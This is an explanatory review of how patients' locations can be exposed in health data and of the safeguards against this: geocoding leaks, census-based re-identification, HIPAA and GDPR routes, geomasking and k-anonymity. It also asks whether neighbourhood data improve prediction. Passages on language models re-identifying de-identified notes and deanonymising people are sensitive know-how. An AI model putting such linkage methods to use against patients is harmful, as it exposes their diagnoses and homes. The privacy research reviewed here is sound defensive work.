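Online geocoding can reveal a patient's diagnosis to the geocoding service, even if researchers never send it. Popular geocoding tools include free packages for the statistics program R, which send each address to a service such as Google Maps or OpenStreetMap. *The Disclosure of Personally Identifiable Information in Studies of Neighborhood Contexts* (Rundle, Bader and Mooney, 2022) uses an imaginary study to explain how such a service could infer the diagnosis.

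In their example, researchers at Columbia University's medical centre want to know whether COVID-19 patients from poorer neighbourhoods are more likely to die. They send the patients' addresses to an online geocoder. The service also receives the sending computer's IP address, which points to the medical centre. If the service requires an account key, it can also link the request to the researcher's earlier ones. The researchers then publish an article that, as good practice requires, names the hospital, the disease, the geocoding service and the number of addresses. Anyone with access to the service's logs could now work out that a COVID-19 patient lived at each address.

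Some researchers try to hide their patients among randomly chosen addresses. This works poorly because a hospital's patients tend to cluster, and a list long enough to hide them might have to include every address in the area the hospital serves. Others use a virtual private network, which conceals the sender from the geocoding service but may reveal the same information to the network's operator. Rundle and colleagues recommend software that runs entirely on the hospital's own computers, or a contract that obliges the outside service to protect the data. They don't report a case in which a geocoding company inferred anyone's illness, but using an outside service still sends patients' addresses out of the hospital.

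### When other data give the place away

Hospitals that delete the tract number from a shared file, or replace it with a random code, often keep the tract's census statistics because researchers need them. But the Census Bureau publishes those statistics for every tract, so someone with the file can look for the tract whose figures match.

Rough arithmetic suggests that a few local statistics can identify a census tract. The United States has about 84,000 tracts. If their poverty rates were spread evenly from 0 to 99 percent, about 840 tracts would share each whole-number rate. A second, unrelated percentage would narrow those to about eight, and a third would usually leave one. Real values cluster, and the statistics are correlated, since poor tracts also tend to have low incomes and fewer graduates, so it would take more than three. But files often contain more than three, and a median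 income given to the dollar can be nearly unique by itself. Someone who knows that the patients all attended one Chicago hospital also has far fewer tracts to search.

Software already does this kind of matching for a different purpose. *NeighborhoodMatcher Paper* describes a student project that helps researchers add neighbourhood measures to a study. For each participant, the program looks for the tract whose published figures all fall within a set percentage of the participant's, then copies over the new measure. It has to identify the tract before it can record a scrambled label in place of the official tract number.

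This affects the choice between recording a deprivation index and recording the figures behind it. Millions of people share Marsh's deprivation score if it is given in tenths. But if her record gives the exact poverty, income, employment and education figures for her tract, those figures may identify the tract, and her sex and year of birth would then narrow the group to about 25 people. Her full birth date would very probably single her out. A file with no place names can therefore be nearly as revealing as one with tract numbers. Rounding the figures would reduce the risk but lose some detail.

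Published census tables may also reveal information about individuals directly. *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* describes the Census Bureau's test of this on its own tables. For each block, software searched for a set of residents consistent with the published tables. The Bureau then matched these reconstructed people to named records from elsewhere to infer their race and ethnicity. The paper disputes the usual reading of the result and compares the Bureau's attack with what it calls a "non-attack", which also infers race and ethnicity from prior knowledge and the released data. Similarly, if everyone on Marsh's block is white, anyone who knows she lives there can infer her race without finding her record.

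Other measurements can also reveal a place. In *Re-identification Risks in HIPAA Safe Harbor Data*, a team redacted data from an environmental health study to the standard of HIPAA's Safe Harbor rule, which lists the identifiers that must be removed, and then tried to re-identify the participants. The team correctly separated the records of participants from two California communities, Bolinas and Atchison Village. When the data also included exact birth years, which the rule allows, the team named 8 of the 32 participants from Atchison Village. This rate is much higher than Golle's national figure for birth year would suggest, because the team had narrowed the search to one small community and could use the rest of each record.

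### Language models and leaking models

Doctors' notes contain many more clues than a table does, and language models can read them in bulk. In *Paradox of De-identification*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a standard program to remove names, addresses and other identifiers from 222,949 notes on 170,283 patients at NYU Langone, a New York hospital. They trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to guess six facts from the remaining text: the patient's sex, borough and type of insurance, whether the patient's ZIP code was richer or poorer than the median, and the year and month of the note.

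The model predicted a patient's borough with an AUC of 0.78 from notes without identifiers and 0.83 from notes with them, so removing the identifiers hid little of what the model could use. Diagnosis alone gave an AUC of 0.59, which is only slightly better than chance but suggests that illness carries some information about where people live.

The team next searched the hospital's patient list for people who matched the guesses, and calculated how often a random pick among them would be the right patient. The best result was 0.34%, about one in 300. Always guessing the most common values would have succeeded 0.0091% of the time, so the model improved the odds about 37-fold, but they were still low.

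That simulation gave the attacker a complete list of the hospital's patients, with the facts needed for matching, and notes with known answers to train on. Few outsiders have either. But BERT is tiny by 2026 standards, and the simulated attacker ignored clues such as an unusual hobby that might lead to a social media page. Jiang and colleagues argue that even 0.34% matters at scale, since it would mean about 170 people in a public dataset of some 50,000 patients.

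Newer models may reduce the work of linking records more than they change how linking is done. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) revisits two well-known cases, in which people were identified from Netflix film ratings and from AOL search logs, and tests whether AI agents can do work that once took experts much effort. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) breaks the task of identifying online accounts into stages that a language model can carry out on large datasets. Neither task involves hospital records, but hospitals now have less reason to assume that linkage is too laborious to be worthwhile.

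Precise locations make re-identification even easier. *Anonymous in Name Only* (2026), a re-identification exercise on Google search data from Ireland, traced postal codes in the data to private homes. It notes that language models and a mapping service could automate this checking, then search public sources for the owners. An Irish postal code belongs to a single address, so a rule that allows postal codes in health data would permit far more precise locations in Ireland than in Chicago.

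A patient can also stand out without a location. *PrivMeSA* (2026) describes a medical AI system designed to protect privacy. In a test for it, a language model collects details such as a patient's demographics, vital signs and reason for coming to the emergency department from messages sent to specialists. It then looks for matches in a registry of 205,504 patients and counts the patient as re-identified if it finds ten or fewer. The registry has no names, so the test doesn't actually identify anyone.

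The evidence on clinical text is more reassuring. *The Text Beside the Image* (Maier, 2026) describes a study that used 15 detectors to find and replace identifying words in medical documents. Maier, one of the researchers, concludes with some qualifications that the process "has become very safe" when enough detectors work together. The two studies are compatible, because good detectors can remove Marsh's name and street from a note, but the diagnoses that Jiang and colleagues used have to stay for the note to be useful.

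A trained model might also reveal information about patients in its training data. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour et al., 2025) tested a model that generates likely continuations of a patient's record. Given only basic facts such as age and sex, the model predicted infectious disease, substance abuse and mental illness at close to chance, with AUCs between 0.55 and 0.62. The AUCs rose to between 0.72 and 0.75 when the model was given the first 50 codes from the patient's record.

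Better predictions don't prove a leak, because a good model should infer illness from relevant evidence. In one case, the model predicted HIV from a blood result that is common in people with HIV. More worryingly, it predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of its attempts when given little more than a 48-year-old's history of falls and a short emergency visit. This could mean that it had memorised something about that patient.

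*Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models* (2026) separates the two explanations by comparing how well a model reconstructed the histories of patients whose records were in its training data and patients whose records were not. It did about equally well on both groups, so most of its success came from general medical patterns. The researchers also planted random labels in the training data, which a model could reproduce only by memorising them, and detected weak traces of these labels across the group as a whole. They found no reliable way to reconstruct a particular patient's record.

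A much simpler model could expose a patient through location. Suppose Marsh's clinic publishes its regression for missed appointments, with a separate coefficient for every ZIP code. If one ZIP code had only one patient, with one appointment, and the clinic did no smoothing, a very large positive coefficient would show that the patient missed it and a very large negative one that the patient came. A neighbour who knew which resident used the clinic could learn from the published formula whether that person missed the appointment.

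### Attacks and known harm

Most of these attacks are demonstrations by researchers, and their success rates depend heavily on how well the data was protected. El Emam and colleagues reviewed 14 attacks in which someone had actually re-identified people rather than simulated it. On average, the attackers identified 34% of the records in health datasets, but the studies were mostly small and so varied that the true average could have been anywhere from 0 to 74%. Only one of the health datasets had been de-identified to a recognised standard, and attackers identified 0.013% of its records, about one in 7,700. One test is too few to show that the standard works in general, but it suggests that the famous successes are better evidence of the risk in badly protected files than in carefully prepared ones.

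Reports of harm outside research are scarcer. Seastedt, Schwab and colleagues (2022), in *Global healthcare fairness*, searched five years of coverage in more than 10,000 US publications and found 186 stories about re-identification. Twenty-three discussed an actual case, and none of those cases involved health data. The researchers argue for sharing more data, and their search supports the view that the danger has been mostly theoretical. But the search could only find cases that became public. Someone who re-identifies a patient for gain has good reason to keep quiet, and the patient may never find out.

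At least one case did become public, in Canada. *Evaluating the risk of patient re-identification from adverse drug event reports* describes how a national broadcaster obtained the government's database of suspected drug reactions and matched the record of a 26-year-old woman who had died to published obituaries. The broadcaster then contacted her family for a story about the drug. *Musings on privacy issues in health research* adds that the journalists had narrowed the search to four possible people and contacted all four families. El Emam and colleagues also mention an anecdote about a banker who used loan applications to find borrowers in a cancer registry. If it is true, the banker needed no voter list, because the bank already had a list of names.

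Records that still include names have caused much more visible trouble. Seastedt and colleagues found that hacking was the most common type of health information breach reported to the US government between late 2019 and late 2021, at 72%. A thief who copies a hospital's patient database gets names and addresses together, so they don't need to link the records to another source to identify patients.

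Authorised holders can also use addresses for new purposes. Techdirt's *medical data* page reported in July 2026 that US immigration authorities had obtained home addresses and ethnicities from Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes, to find people to deport. Techdirt calls the transfer illegal, and opponents have challenged it in court. Leaving location out of a prediction model would not have protected these patients, because Medicaid would still have held their addresses.

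## Privacy safeguards and what they cost

HIPAA, the US health privacy law, allows a hospital to use its own patients' addresses. Ellen Marsh's hospital may geocode her home and run a model on the result, as long as only staff who need the data for their work can see it. Stricter rules apply when the hospital wants to share patient data or treat it as no longer identifiable. For these cases, the regulation, reproduced in eCFR's *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information*, offers a checklist, an expert's judgement or a contract, each of which preserves a different amount of location detail.

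### What HIPAA lets a hospital share

The checklist, known as Safe Harbor, requires the hospital to remove 18 kinds of identifier. These include any location smaller than a state, such as city, county, ZIP code and "their equivalent geocodes". The hospital may keep only the first three digits of a ZIP code, and only if all the ZIP codes that begin with them contain more than 20,000 people in total. Otherwise it must change the digits to 000. It may keep years but no other part of a date, and it must put everyone over 89 into a single age group. It must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify someone.

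Marsh's record would then give her sex, her year of birth and the digits 606, which cover most of Chicago, about 2.7 million people. Some 17,000 of them share her sex and year of birth, so an attacker could not single her out using a voter list. Even in an area just over Safe Harbor's population threshold, more than a hundred people would match. Safe Harbor gives less protection against clues elsewhere in the file, such as the environmental measurements that revealed two Californian communities.

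HIPAA's Safe Harbor method removes nearly all local detail, since Chicago's richest and poorest streets share the same three-digit ZIP code prefix. Hospitals must also remove tract numbers and coordinates. On a plain reading, they must remove geomasked points too, because these are still geocodes for areas smaller than a state. A hospital may give each record a code so that it can find the patient again, but it may not derive the code from information about the patient. The practical reason is that if the hospital scrambled tract numbers with a standard public function, anyone could run the same function on all 84,000 or so tracts and match each result to its tract.

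Expert Determination replaces the checklist with a statistician's judgement. The expert must find that the risk of an "anticipated recipient" identifying a patient is "very small", and document how they reached that view. The regulation gives no number for "very small". Because the test depends on who will receive the data, an expert could approve census tract numbers for a university team and refuse them for a public download.

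*OCR releases HIPAA Privacy Rule guidance on de-identifying PHI* (HealthBlawg, 2012) summarises federal guidance, which suggests weighing whether a fact stays the same long enough to be matched, whether outsiders can obtain it, and how far it singles a person out. A laboratory value may be distinctive, but it rarely appears in any other source. Demographic facts are risky by all three criteria, and so is a home address, since most people stay put for years and voter lists record where they live. An expert who wants to keep the census tract will therefore usually have to remove something else, most obviously the full birth date. HealthBlawg also highlights the idea that an expert's determination should expire, which seems wise now that language models are making linkage easier.

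The contract route is called a limited data set. According to Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations*, the US health department had heard many concerns by 2002 that the de-identification standard could limit important research. A limited data set leaves out names and street addresses but may keep the town, five-digit ZIP code and full dates. It can therefore contain ZIP code, sex and birth date, the combination that singles out most Americans. Unlike Safe Harbor's list of exclusions, its list does not mention equivalent geocodes, so a census tract number may arguably stay.

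Marsh's protection here is an agreement in which the recipient promises not to identify or contact anyone, to use appropriate safeguards and to report any misuse it learns of. The recipient may use the data only for research, public health or health care operations. An honest researcher will follow these terms, but they don't bind a thief who copies the file and can match it to a voter list.

A new HIPAA rule, published on 19 November 2026, very probably doesn't change any of this. The health department's proposed version (HHS, 2021) changed only one part of the section that contains Safe Harbor, the part on checking the identity of people who ask for records. *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by GAO, the congressional watchdog, lists the final rule's aims as easier access for patients and better coordination of care. The rule takes effect on 19 January 2027, and hospitals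 then have 180 days to comply, according to *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule* (Pennic, 2026).

The rule may still matter for addresses. The draft allowed a hospital to give a patient's identifiable information to a social services agency or community organisation to coordinate their care, and Pennic lists such disclosures in the final version. Marsh's hospital could pass her name and address to a charity that arranges lifts to appointments. HIPAA does not bind most such charities, so her address could be held in more places with weaker protection.

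### Pseudonymised locations in Europe

Once a file meets the Safe Harbor standard, HIPAA no longer covers it, even if the hospital keeps a key that links each code to a name. Under Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), however, such a file is pseudonymised and remains personal data for a hospital that holds the key. The hospital needs a legal basis for using it and must collect no more data than the purpose requires. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that the regulation's definition of personal data explicitly mentions location.

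In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *EDPS v SRB* that pseudonymised data may not be personal data for a recipient who lacks the key and has no realistic means of identifying anyone. This brings the European test closer to Expert Determination, which also looks at the recipient. But it is hard to argue that someone who receives home coordinates has no such means, because they can look up the building without the key.

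For sharing outside the institution, Ribeiro and colleagues recommend never handing over coordinates, exact addresses or complete postcodes. They would split the work so that nobody needs to see everything:

1. A database administrator sends a mapping specialist the addresses with a code for each, in an encrypted file that contains no names.
2. The specialist geocodes them in-house, works out each home's exposure to, say, traffic pollution, and sends the results back.
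3. The researcher receives the exposures and the health data, but no addresses. If the study has to group patients by area, each area gets a made-up code.

The researcher never learns where patients live, and the specialist can tell who is ill only if being on the list reveals it. The arrangement takes staff time, and it fails if the researcher receives made-up area codes along with exact census figures that identify the tract.

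The European Health Data Space, an EU regulation whose rules on research use mostly apply from March 2029, controls where researchers analyse health data. A researcher applies to a national health data access body for a permit. The body provides anonymised data unless the project requires pseudonymised data, and the researcher analyses it in a secure environment and may take out only anonymous results. The regulation also forbids re-identification. Under HIPAA, by contrast, a researcher who signs a data use agreement receives a copy of the limited data set.

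### Moving the points

Geomasking is for data that will leave the building, usually as a map. Zandbergen (2014), in *Ensuring Confidentiality of Geocoded Health Data*, reviewed the methods. Early proposals included shifting, rotating or stretching the whole map at once, which preserves the pattern perfectly but makes it pointless to lay the map over roads or pollution data. It is also fragile, because anyone who recognises two of the homes can work out the shift, rotation and scale and undo them for everyone. Researchers now mostly move each point separately. The ring or "donut" method sets a minimum distance r as well as a maximum R:

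1. Convert the home's coordinates to metres east and north of some origin.
2. Draw a random direction between 0° and 360°.
3. Draw a random number u between 0 and 1 and calculate the distance d = √(r² + u(R² − r²)).
4. Move the point by d in that direction and publish the new position.

With r = 100 m, R = 500 m and u = 0.5, the distance is √130,000, or about 361 m. If the direction is 30° north of east, Marsh's point moves 312 m east and 180 m north.

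The square root spreads the masked points evenly over the ring. Without it, points would bunch near the true home, because there is less ground close to the centre than further out. In a plain circle with a 500 m radius, drawing the distance evenly between 0 and 500 m leaves 20% of patients within 100 m of their real address, compared with 4% when points are spread evenly over the ground. That gap is considerable, although Zandbergen describes the two versions as only slightly different. Adding an inner limit of 100 m keeps all patients' masked points at least that far from home, and excludes only 4% of the circle's area.

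A simpler method moves every point the same distance in a random direction, but it gives much weaker protection than it appears to. An attacker who knows the distance is 500 m can draw a circle of that radius around the published point and consider only the homes on the line. In a city with 3,000 people per square kilometre, that leaves about 190 people, allowing 20 m for the width of a building. If the point could have come from anywhere inside the circle, there would be about 2,360.

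Readers often can't judge any of this from published maps. Zandbergen found studies that described their points only as "jittered", and one that reported "1% random noise" without specifying what the 1% was a percentage of. An English study of tuberculosis in cattle gave more detail, reporting that each farm had been moved at random within a disc of 5 km radius.

### How many people a ring hides

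A ring covering the area between 100 and 500 m from its centre measures π(0.5² − 0.1²) = 0.754 square kilometres. It would contain about 2,260 people in a city with 3,000 people per square kilometre, but only about 8, perhaps in three houses, in countryside with 10 per square kilometre.

Moving a point by the same distance also does more damage in some areas than in others. City tracts are small, so a move of a few hundred metres often puts a point in a different tract. The table assumes that areas are square, that they have the average populations given earlier, and that people are evenly spread within them.

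| People per km² | People in the ring | Of these, same sex and birth year | Points in the wrong tract | Points in the wrong block group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 2,260 | 14 | 35% | 56% |
| 500 | 377 | 2 | 15% | 25% |
| 10 | 8 | fewer than 1 | 2% | 4% |

Real boundaries are more irregular than squares, so the true error would be somewhat higher. A ring of fixed size still causes the most error in densely populated areas, where patients are already well hidden, and gives the least protection in sparsely populated areas, where it causes little error. Zandbergen reports wide agreement that points should move further where fewer people live. Hiding a rural patient among 2,260 people requires a ring with 300 times the area, which moves points about 17 times as far, between 1.7 and 8.7 km.

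The column for sex and birth year matters if the map comes with a table of patients. Only 14 of Marsh's 2,260 neighbours match the sex and age given for her in the article. If only some residents could be the patient, only those should be counted. The cattle farms, for instance, could be confused only with the other farms within 5 km, however many people lived there.

Geomasking stops someone from reading an address straight off a map, but masking the same home repeatedly weakens the protection. If a hospital masks the same homes afresh for every quarterly report, an attacker can average the copies to estimate the true locations, as Cassa, Wieland and Mandl showed for a related method. With the 100–500 m ring, the typical (root-mean-square) error of one copy is about 360 m. Averaging ten copies reduces it to 114 m, and averaging a hundred reduces it to 36 m. The hospital can easily prevent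 this by masking each home once, storing the result and using it every time.

### Grouping patients: k-anonymity

Moving a patient's recorded location to a point within a ring around their home makes it harder to identify the house, but doesn't protect the other columns in the file. k-anonymity, a standard that Sweeney helped develop, covers all the chosen quasi-identifiers together. It requires every combination of their values in the file to appear in at least k records.

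Suppose Marsh is the only 58-year-old woman from her ZIP code in her hospital's file, and the hospital wants k = 5. It can give her age as 55–59 and check whether at least four other women match. If fewer than four do, it can shorten the ZIP code, widen the age band again, or leave her record out. Someone who compares her voter-list entry with the file will then find at least five records that could be hers.

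Being in a group of five doesn't always protect Marsh. If all five women have diabetes, a neighbour who knows she is in the file learns her diagnosis without working out which record is hers. A second hospital can also expose her diagnosis by publishing a file that includes her but groups its patients differently, because the two groups of five may have only one diagnosis in common. The standard covers only the columns that somebody thought to treat as quasi-identifiers, which may not include exact census figures.

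In a densely populated ZIP code, most patients resemble enough others that their details can stay in the file. The records of patients in remote areas, very old patients and members of small minorities lose the most detail or are removed entirely, so a model trained on the file learns least about these patients.

### Geo-indistinguishability

Rings and groups both depend on guesses about what an attacker knows. Andrés, Bordenabe and colleagues (2013), in *Geo-Indistinguishability*, proposed a guarantee that does not, meant originally for phone users who want local search results without revealing exactly where they are. The method moves each point at random, and the probability density of landing at one particular spot a distance d away is

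(ε²/2π) e^(−εd)

Here ε sets the strength of the protection, and a smaller value means more noise. The guarantee is that, for two possible homes a distance D apart, the published point is at most e^(εD) times as likely to have come from one as from the other.

With ε = ln 4 / 200 m, that ratio is 4 for homes 200 m apart. An attacker who thought two such homes equally likely before seeing the map can be at most 80% sure of one afterwards. For homes 100 m apart the ratio is 2, so the limit is 67%. These limits hold even if the attacker knows the method and ε. A ring doesn't give this protection, because a published point rules out any home less than 100 m or more than 500 m away.

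The density formula also gives the cost. All the spots at distance d lie on a circle of length 2πd, so the density for the distance itself is ε²d e^(−εd). Its average is

∫ d × ε²d e^(−εd) dd = ε² × 2/ε³ = 2/ε

which comes to about 290 m with this ε. The ring's average is about 340 m, so the two are comparable, but the new method is less even. It leaves 15% of points within 100 m of home and sends 14% further than 500 m, with no upper limit.

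Repetition also weakens this guarantee, but by a known amount. Two independent copies raise the ratio for homes 200 m apart from 4 to 16, and three raise it to 64, when the attacker can be 98% sure which home is the patient's.

The guarantee also doesn't depend on how many people live nearby. It makes homes 200 m apart hard to distinguish, which helps Marsh in Chicago. For a farmer whose nearest neighbour is a kilometre away, the ratio can be as high as 4⁵, or 1,024. To protect the farmer at that distance as well as Marsh is protected at 200 m, the hospital would have to cut ε to a fifth and move the farmer's recorded location by an average of more than 1.4 km.

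### What blurring does to an analysis

Most tests of masking have measured whether an outbreak can still be detected on the map. Cassa, Grannis and colleagues (2006), in *A Context-Sensitive Approach to Anonymizing Spatial Surveillance Data*, added artificial clusters of patients to real emergency department visits for respiratory illness. They then moved each patient's mapped location by a distance that depended on local population density. When the average move was 250 m, the share of clusters found by a standard detection program fell by less than 4%. The program's specificity, the share of cluster-free cases it correctly did not flag, fell by less than 1%.

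In *Mapping Health Data*, Hampton, Fitch and colleagues (2010) compared the ring with ordinary random movement. The ring scored at least 42.7% better on measures of privacy and less than 4.8% worse on detecting clusters. Both methods detected clusters better than grouping the points by area. In *Privacy Protection Versus Cluster Detection in Spatial Epidemiology*, Olson, Grannis and Mandl (2006) had also found that grouping patients at the centre of their ZIP code or tract, instead of using exact addresses, made the program miss more of the simulated outbreaks, especially those that straddled a boundary. Zandbergen likewise considers grouped data much less useful for this sort of work.

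These results are encouraging for disease surveillance, but the clusters were simulated, and an outbreak that spreads over several kilometres can still be seen after each patient's recorded home is moved 250 m. A prediction model may use more local information. If it uses greenery within 250 m of the home, moving the point by the ring's average of 340 m means that only about a fifth of the measured area is still within the correct circle. The distance to a clinic 10 km away would hardly change.

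Neighbourhood poverty falls in between. In the table, 35% of masked city points land in the wrong tract, but neighbouring tracts are often similar. If their poverty rates have a correlation of 0.6, the masked rate has a correlation of 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.6 = 0.86 with the true one. A regression would then estimate the effect of poverty at about 86% of its real size, understating the difference between rich and poor neighbourhoods. The hospital would not be able to detect this error from the model's output.

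Researchers can easily avoid this problem by looking up the poverty rate at the true address and masking only the point. This reduces privacy somewhat, because an attacker can rule out every home in the ring that is in a tract with a different poverty rate.

### Keeping the address in the building

A hospital that only wants to attach neighbourhood data to its own records doesn't need to blur patients' locations, provided the addresses stay inside the hospital. The main risk is that geocoding software may send them outside. Rundle and colleagues list desktop software such as ArcGIS and the free geocoder PostGIS as options for geocoding locally. They warn that QGIS, a free alternative to ArcGIS, sends addresses to OpenStreetMap by default, and suggest disconnecting the computer from the internet during geocoding.

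An ArcGIS licence can be expensive, whereas many online geocoding tools are free. But a hospital needs a contract under HIPAA to use an outside service lawfully, and Rundle and colleagues estimate that negotiating one may cost at least as much as the licence. Hiding real addresses among decoys takes more skill to do well than geocoding locally. Tor hides the sender by passing messages through several relays, but some relays have been compromised.

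Geocoding addresses on the hospital's own computers prevents an outside geocoding service from learning who is ill. It doesn't protect data the hospital later publishes, and a hacker who gets into the hospital's system will find the addresses and coordinates together. How much accuracy is lost depends on the street data, which the hospital has to keep up to date itself.

Secure research environments apply the same idea to outside researchers. Zandbergen explains that most cancer registries let researchers see individual records only after an ethics review, sometimes only on the premises, and restrict what they may publish. The data keep their full precision, so researchers have no error to correct for. A US National Research Council panel gave a reason for such controls in 2007, concluding that no known technical method adequately reconciled confidentiality with open access and data quality.

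A secure research environment makes it hard to copy the file or match it to an outside list, but it can't stop an authorised user from recognising a neighbour. Someone must also check what leaves it, because a dot map or a coefficient for a one-patient ZIP code is just as revealing once researchers publish it. The main drawback is that researchers must wait for approval, may have to travel, and often can't bring in the extra data or software they want. Zandbergen found these detailed arrangements uncommon outside cancer research.

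### Replacing the address with a score

In *Incorporating a Location-Based Socioeconomic Index into a De-Identified i2b2 Clinical Data Warehouse*, Gardner and colleagues (2019) removed addresses from the research data entirely. They linked patients of Nebraska Medicine, a hospital system, to census estimates for their block groups and loaded the results into a database researchers can search without seeing names. Exact census figures could have identified the block groups, so the team truncated them until no value could identify an area with fewer than 20,000 people, the Safe Harbor threshold.

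A single score can easily meet the 20,000-person threshold, because about 15 average block groups contain that many people. But with three unrelated whole-number percentages, only about 330 Americans on average share each combination. The hospital therefore has to test the combination, because a record can fail even if every column passes on its own.

The threshold also has to be applied to the population the hospital serves, because everyone in a Nebraska hospital's database is a patient there, and most probably live within reach of it. If the hospital serves a million people, a score with ten levels puts about 100,000 in each group, but a score from 1 to 100 puts only about 10,000 in each, which is below the threshold.

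Done carefully, this prevents anyone from using the score to find Marsh's tract, and the record contains no map points to unmask. The score still shows that she lives in a poor area. Researchers can no longer study anything that depends on the area's location, such as distance to a clinic, local pollution or a cluster of cases across several neighbourhoods. They also can't add a different index later, or check how a model performs in one part of the city, unless the hospital has kept the addresses in a separate table and is willing to link them again.

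## Whether location improves clinical prediction

A hospital that already has a patient's diagnoses, prescriptions and past visits may learn little more about the patient's risk from their census tract. People in poor neighbourhoods fall ill more often, but location improves a model's predictions only if it adds predictive information that the rest of the record lacks. The usual test is to train the same model with and without neighbourhood data and compare the two versions on data held out from training.

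### Two large studies with almost no gain

*Value of Neighborhood Socioeconomic Status in Predicting Risk of Outcomes* (Bhavsar, Gao and colleagues, 2018) ran this test in Durham County, North Carolina, where about 85% of residents get their primary care from Duke University's health system. The first model used 41 facts from the record, including age, race, insurance, diagnoses, medications and past visits. The second added a score for the patient's census tract that combined seven census measures, including crowding, unemployment, income and schooling. The team trained both models on 90,097 patients from 2009, tested them on 122,812 from 2012, and followed each group for up to three years. The table gives the C statistic, a version of the AUC for events that happen at different times.

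| Outcome | Record alone | Record and tract score | Tract score alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital stay after an accident | 0.747 | 0.755 | 0.606 |
| Visit to the emergency department | 0.746 | 0.752 | 0.629 |
| Hospital stay for asthma | 0.752 | 0.756 | 0.608 |
| Outpatient visit | 0.674 | 0.677 | 0.507 |
| Hospital stay for influenza | 0.562 | 0.565 | 0.503 |
| Any hospital stay | 0.740 | 0.742 | 0.532 |
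| Hospital stay for stroke | 0.854 | 0.855 | 0.500 |
| Hospital stay for heart attack | 0.892 | 0.892 | 0.525 |

The largest gain was 0.008, for accidents, which means the tract score helps the model put about eight more of every 1,000 pairs of patients in the right order. The result was much the same over periods from 30 days to three years, and when the researchers replaced the score with a broader summary of the census data.

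Schuler, O’Súilleabháin and colleagues (2020), in *Assessment of Value of Neighborhood Socioeconomic Status in Models*, repeated the test on 2.95 million adult members of Kaiser Permanente in Northern California, a health insurer with its own hospitals and doctors. Their models had up to 141 inputs from each member's records, including 117 categories of diagnosis and a forecast of future costs. They added 27 neighbourhood measures covering deprivation, transport, housing, jobs, food, crime, walkability and the environment. They used three kinds of model to predict deaths, costs and use of care over the next year.

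Adding the neighbourhood data to the best model, a neural network, left the AUC unchanged to two decimal places for deaths (0.94), virtual visits (0.86), emergency admissions (0.86), office visits (0.83), planned admissions (0.79) and emergency department visits (0.73). The AUC for high costs fell from 0.85 to 0.84. The researchers concluded that collecting and storing such data may not be worthwhile if the only purpose is to predict risk.

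It was hard for any new input to improve this model's predictions. Body mass index, blood sugar and a score based on laboratory results also added almost nothing once the model had the diagnoses and the cost forecast, even though blood sugar is clearly relevant to health.

### Whether the record already holds the information

Bhavsar's team suspected that the tract score failed because the record already reflected most of what the score measures, so they tried to predict the score from the record. All 41 facts together explained 31.2% of the variation in the score, and age, sex, race and insurance alone explained 28.7%. That is a lot for clinical data, but more than two-thirds of the variation remains unexplained, so overlap can't be the whole reason the score failed.

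The tract score may also add little to some predictions because it predicts little by itself. Alone, it ranked patients' risk of stroke no better than chance, and it did little better for influenza or heart attack (last column of the table). Patients from poorer tracts had these events sooner on average, and the difference was statistically significant, but in a sample this large, a real difference can still be far too small to distinguish higher-risk patients from lower-risk ones. Overlap with the record matters more for accidents, asthma and emergency visits, where the score had some predictive power alone but lost nearly all of it once the model included the record.

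The Kaiser study helps narrow down what the overlap consists of. Its models did not include race, because too many members' records lacked it. Neighbourhood data could therefore have supplied some of the missing information, but adding it didn't improve the models. Perhaps diagnoses and past use of care already capture most of the effects of deprivation that show up within a year. If a model already includes Marsh's diabetes and her three emergency department visits last winter, adding her neighbourhood's poverty may not improve its prediction.

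A New York study, *Comparison of predicting cardiovascular disease hospitalization*, suggests another explanation, that area data are a weak substitute for facts about the patient. The researchers predicted which of 13,715 patients would be hospitalized with cardiovascular disease within five years. They started with a model that used only demographic facts and a summary score for other illnesses, then added education, measured in three ways.

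| Education measure added | AUC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.71 |
| Average for the patient's ZIP code, matched by sex and race | 0.72 |
| Level that a second model predicted for the patient | 0.75 |
| Patient's own answer to a questionnaire | 0.77 |

The paper's text gives the first figure as 0.72, and if that is correct, the ZIP code added nothing. The patient's own education added 0.05 or 0.06, so the basic model lacked this information. The ZIP code could not supply it because the ZIP code's education level matched the patient's own only 47% of the time. The second model, which combined ZIP-level data with facts such as the patient's illnesses and smoking, matched 67% of the time. Some of that gain may come from the personal facts rather than from location.

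The same researchers cite a review of 13 earlier studies that found a similar split. Every study that added social facts about individual patients reported better predictions, but only one of the six that added neighbourhood data to health records did. Bhavsar and colleagues also discuss an Israeli study of 1,178 people discharged from hospital, in which adding personal and neighbourhood measures together raised the C statistic for death after a heart attack from 0.72 to 0.76. This study is sometimes cited in favour of neighbourhood data, but the improvement can't be attributed to neighbourhood measures alone.

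### Heart-risk scores that use location

Location has entered routine care mainly through formulas that predict heart disease. These usually have far fewer inputs than the Duke and Kaiser models and predict risk ten years ahead, so deprivation can add more to their predictions.

British guidelines recommend QRISK3, a formula for predicting cardiovascular disease. Hippisley-Cox, Coupland and Brindle built it from the records of 7.9 million patients in England (*Development and validation of QRISK3 risk prediction algorithms*, 2017). One of its inputs is the Townsend score, a measure of deprivation, for the patient's postcode. At about 43, the average age in the study, five more points of deprivation raise the predicted rate of cardiovascular disease by 47% for women and 18% for men, if all other inputs are equal. By comparison, treated high blood pressure raises a woman's rate by about 70%.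 The formula therefore gives location considerable weight, but this doesn't show how much less accurate it would be without the score.

*Development and validation of a new algorithm for improved cardiovascular risk prediction* (Hippisley-Cox, Coupland and colleagues, 2024) tested QRISK3 on 3.5 million people in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, using zero for everyone's Townsend score because the scores were unavailable. The C statistic for women was 0.831, against 0.862 in England, and calibration was much worse. But the data from those three nations also lacked the links to hospital and death records that the English data had, so many events were missing, and nobody can tell how much of the drop came from the missing scores.

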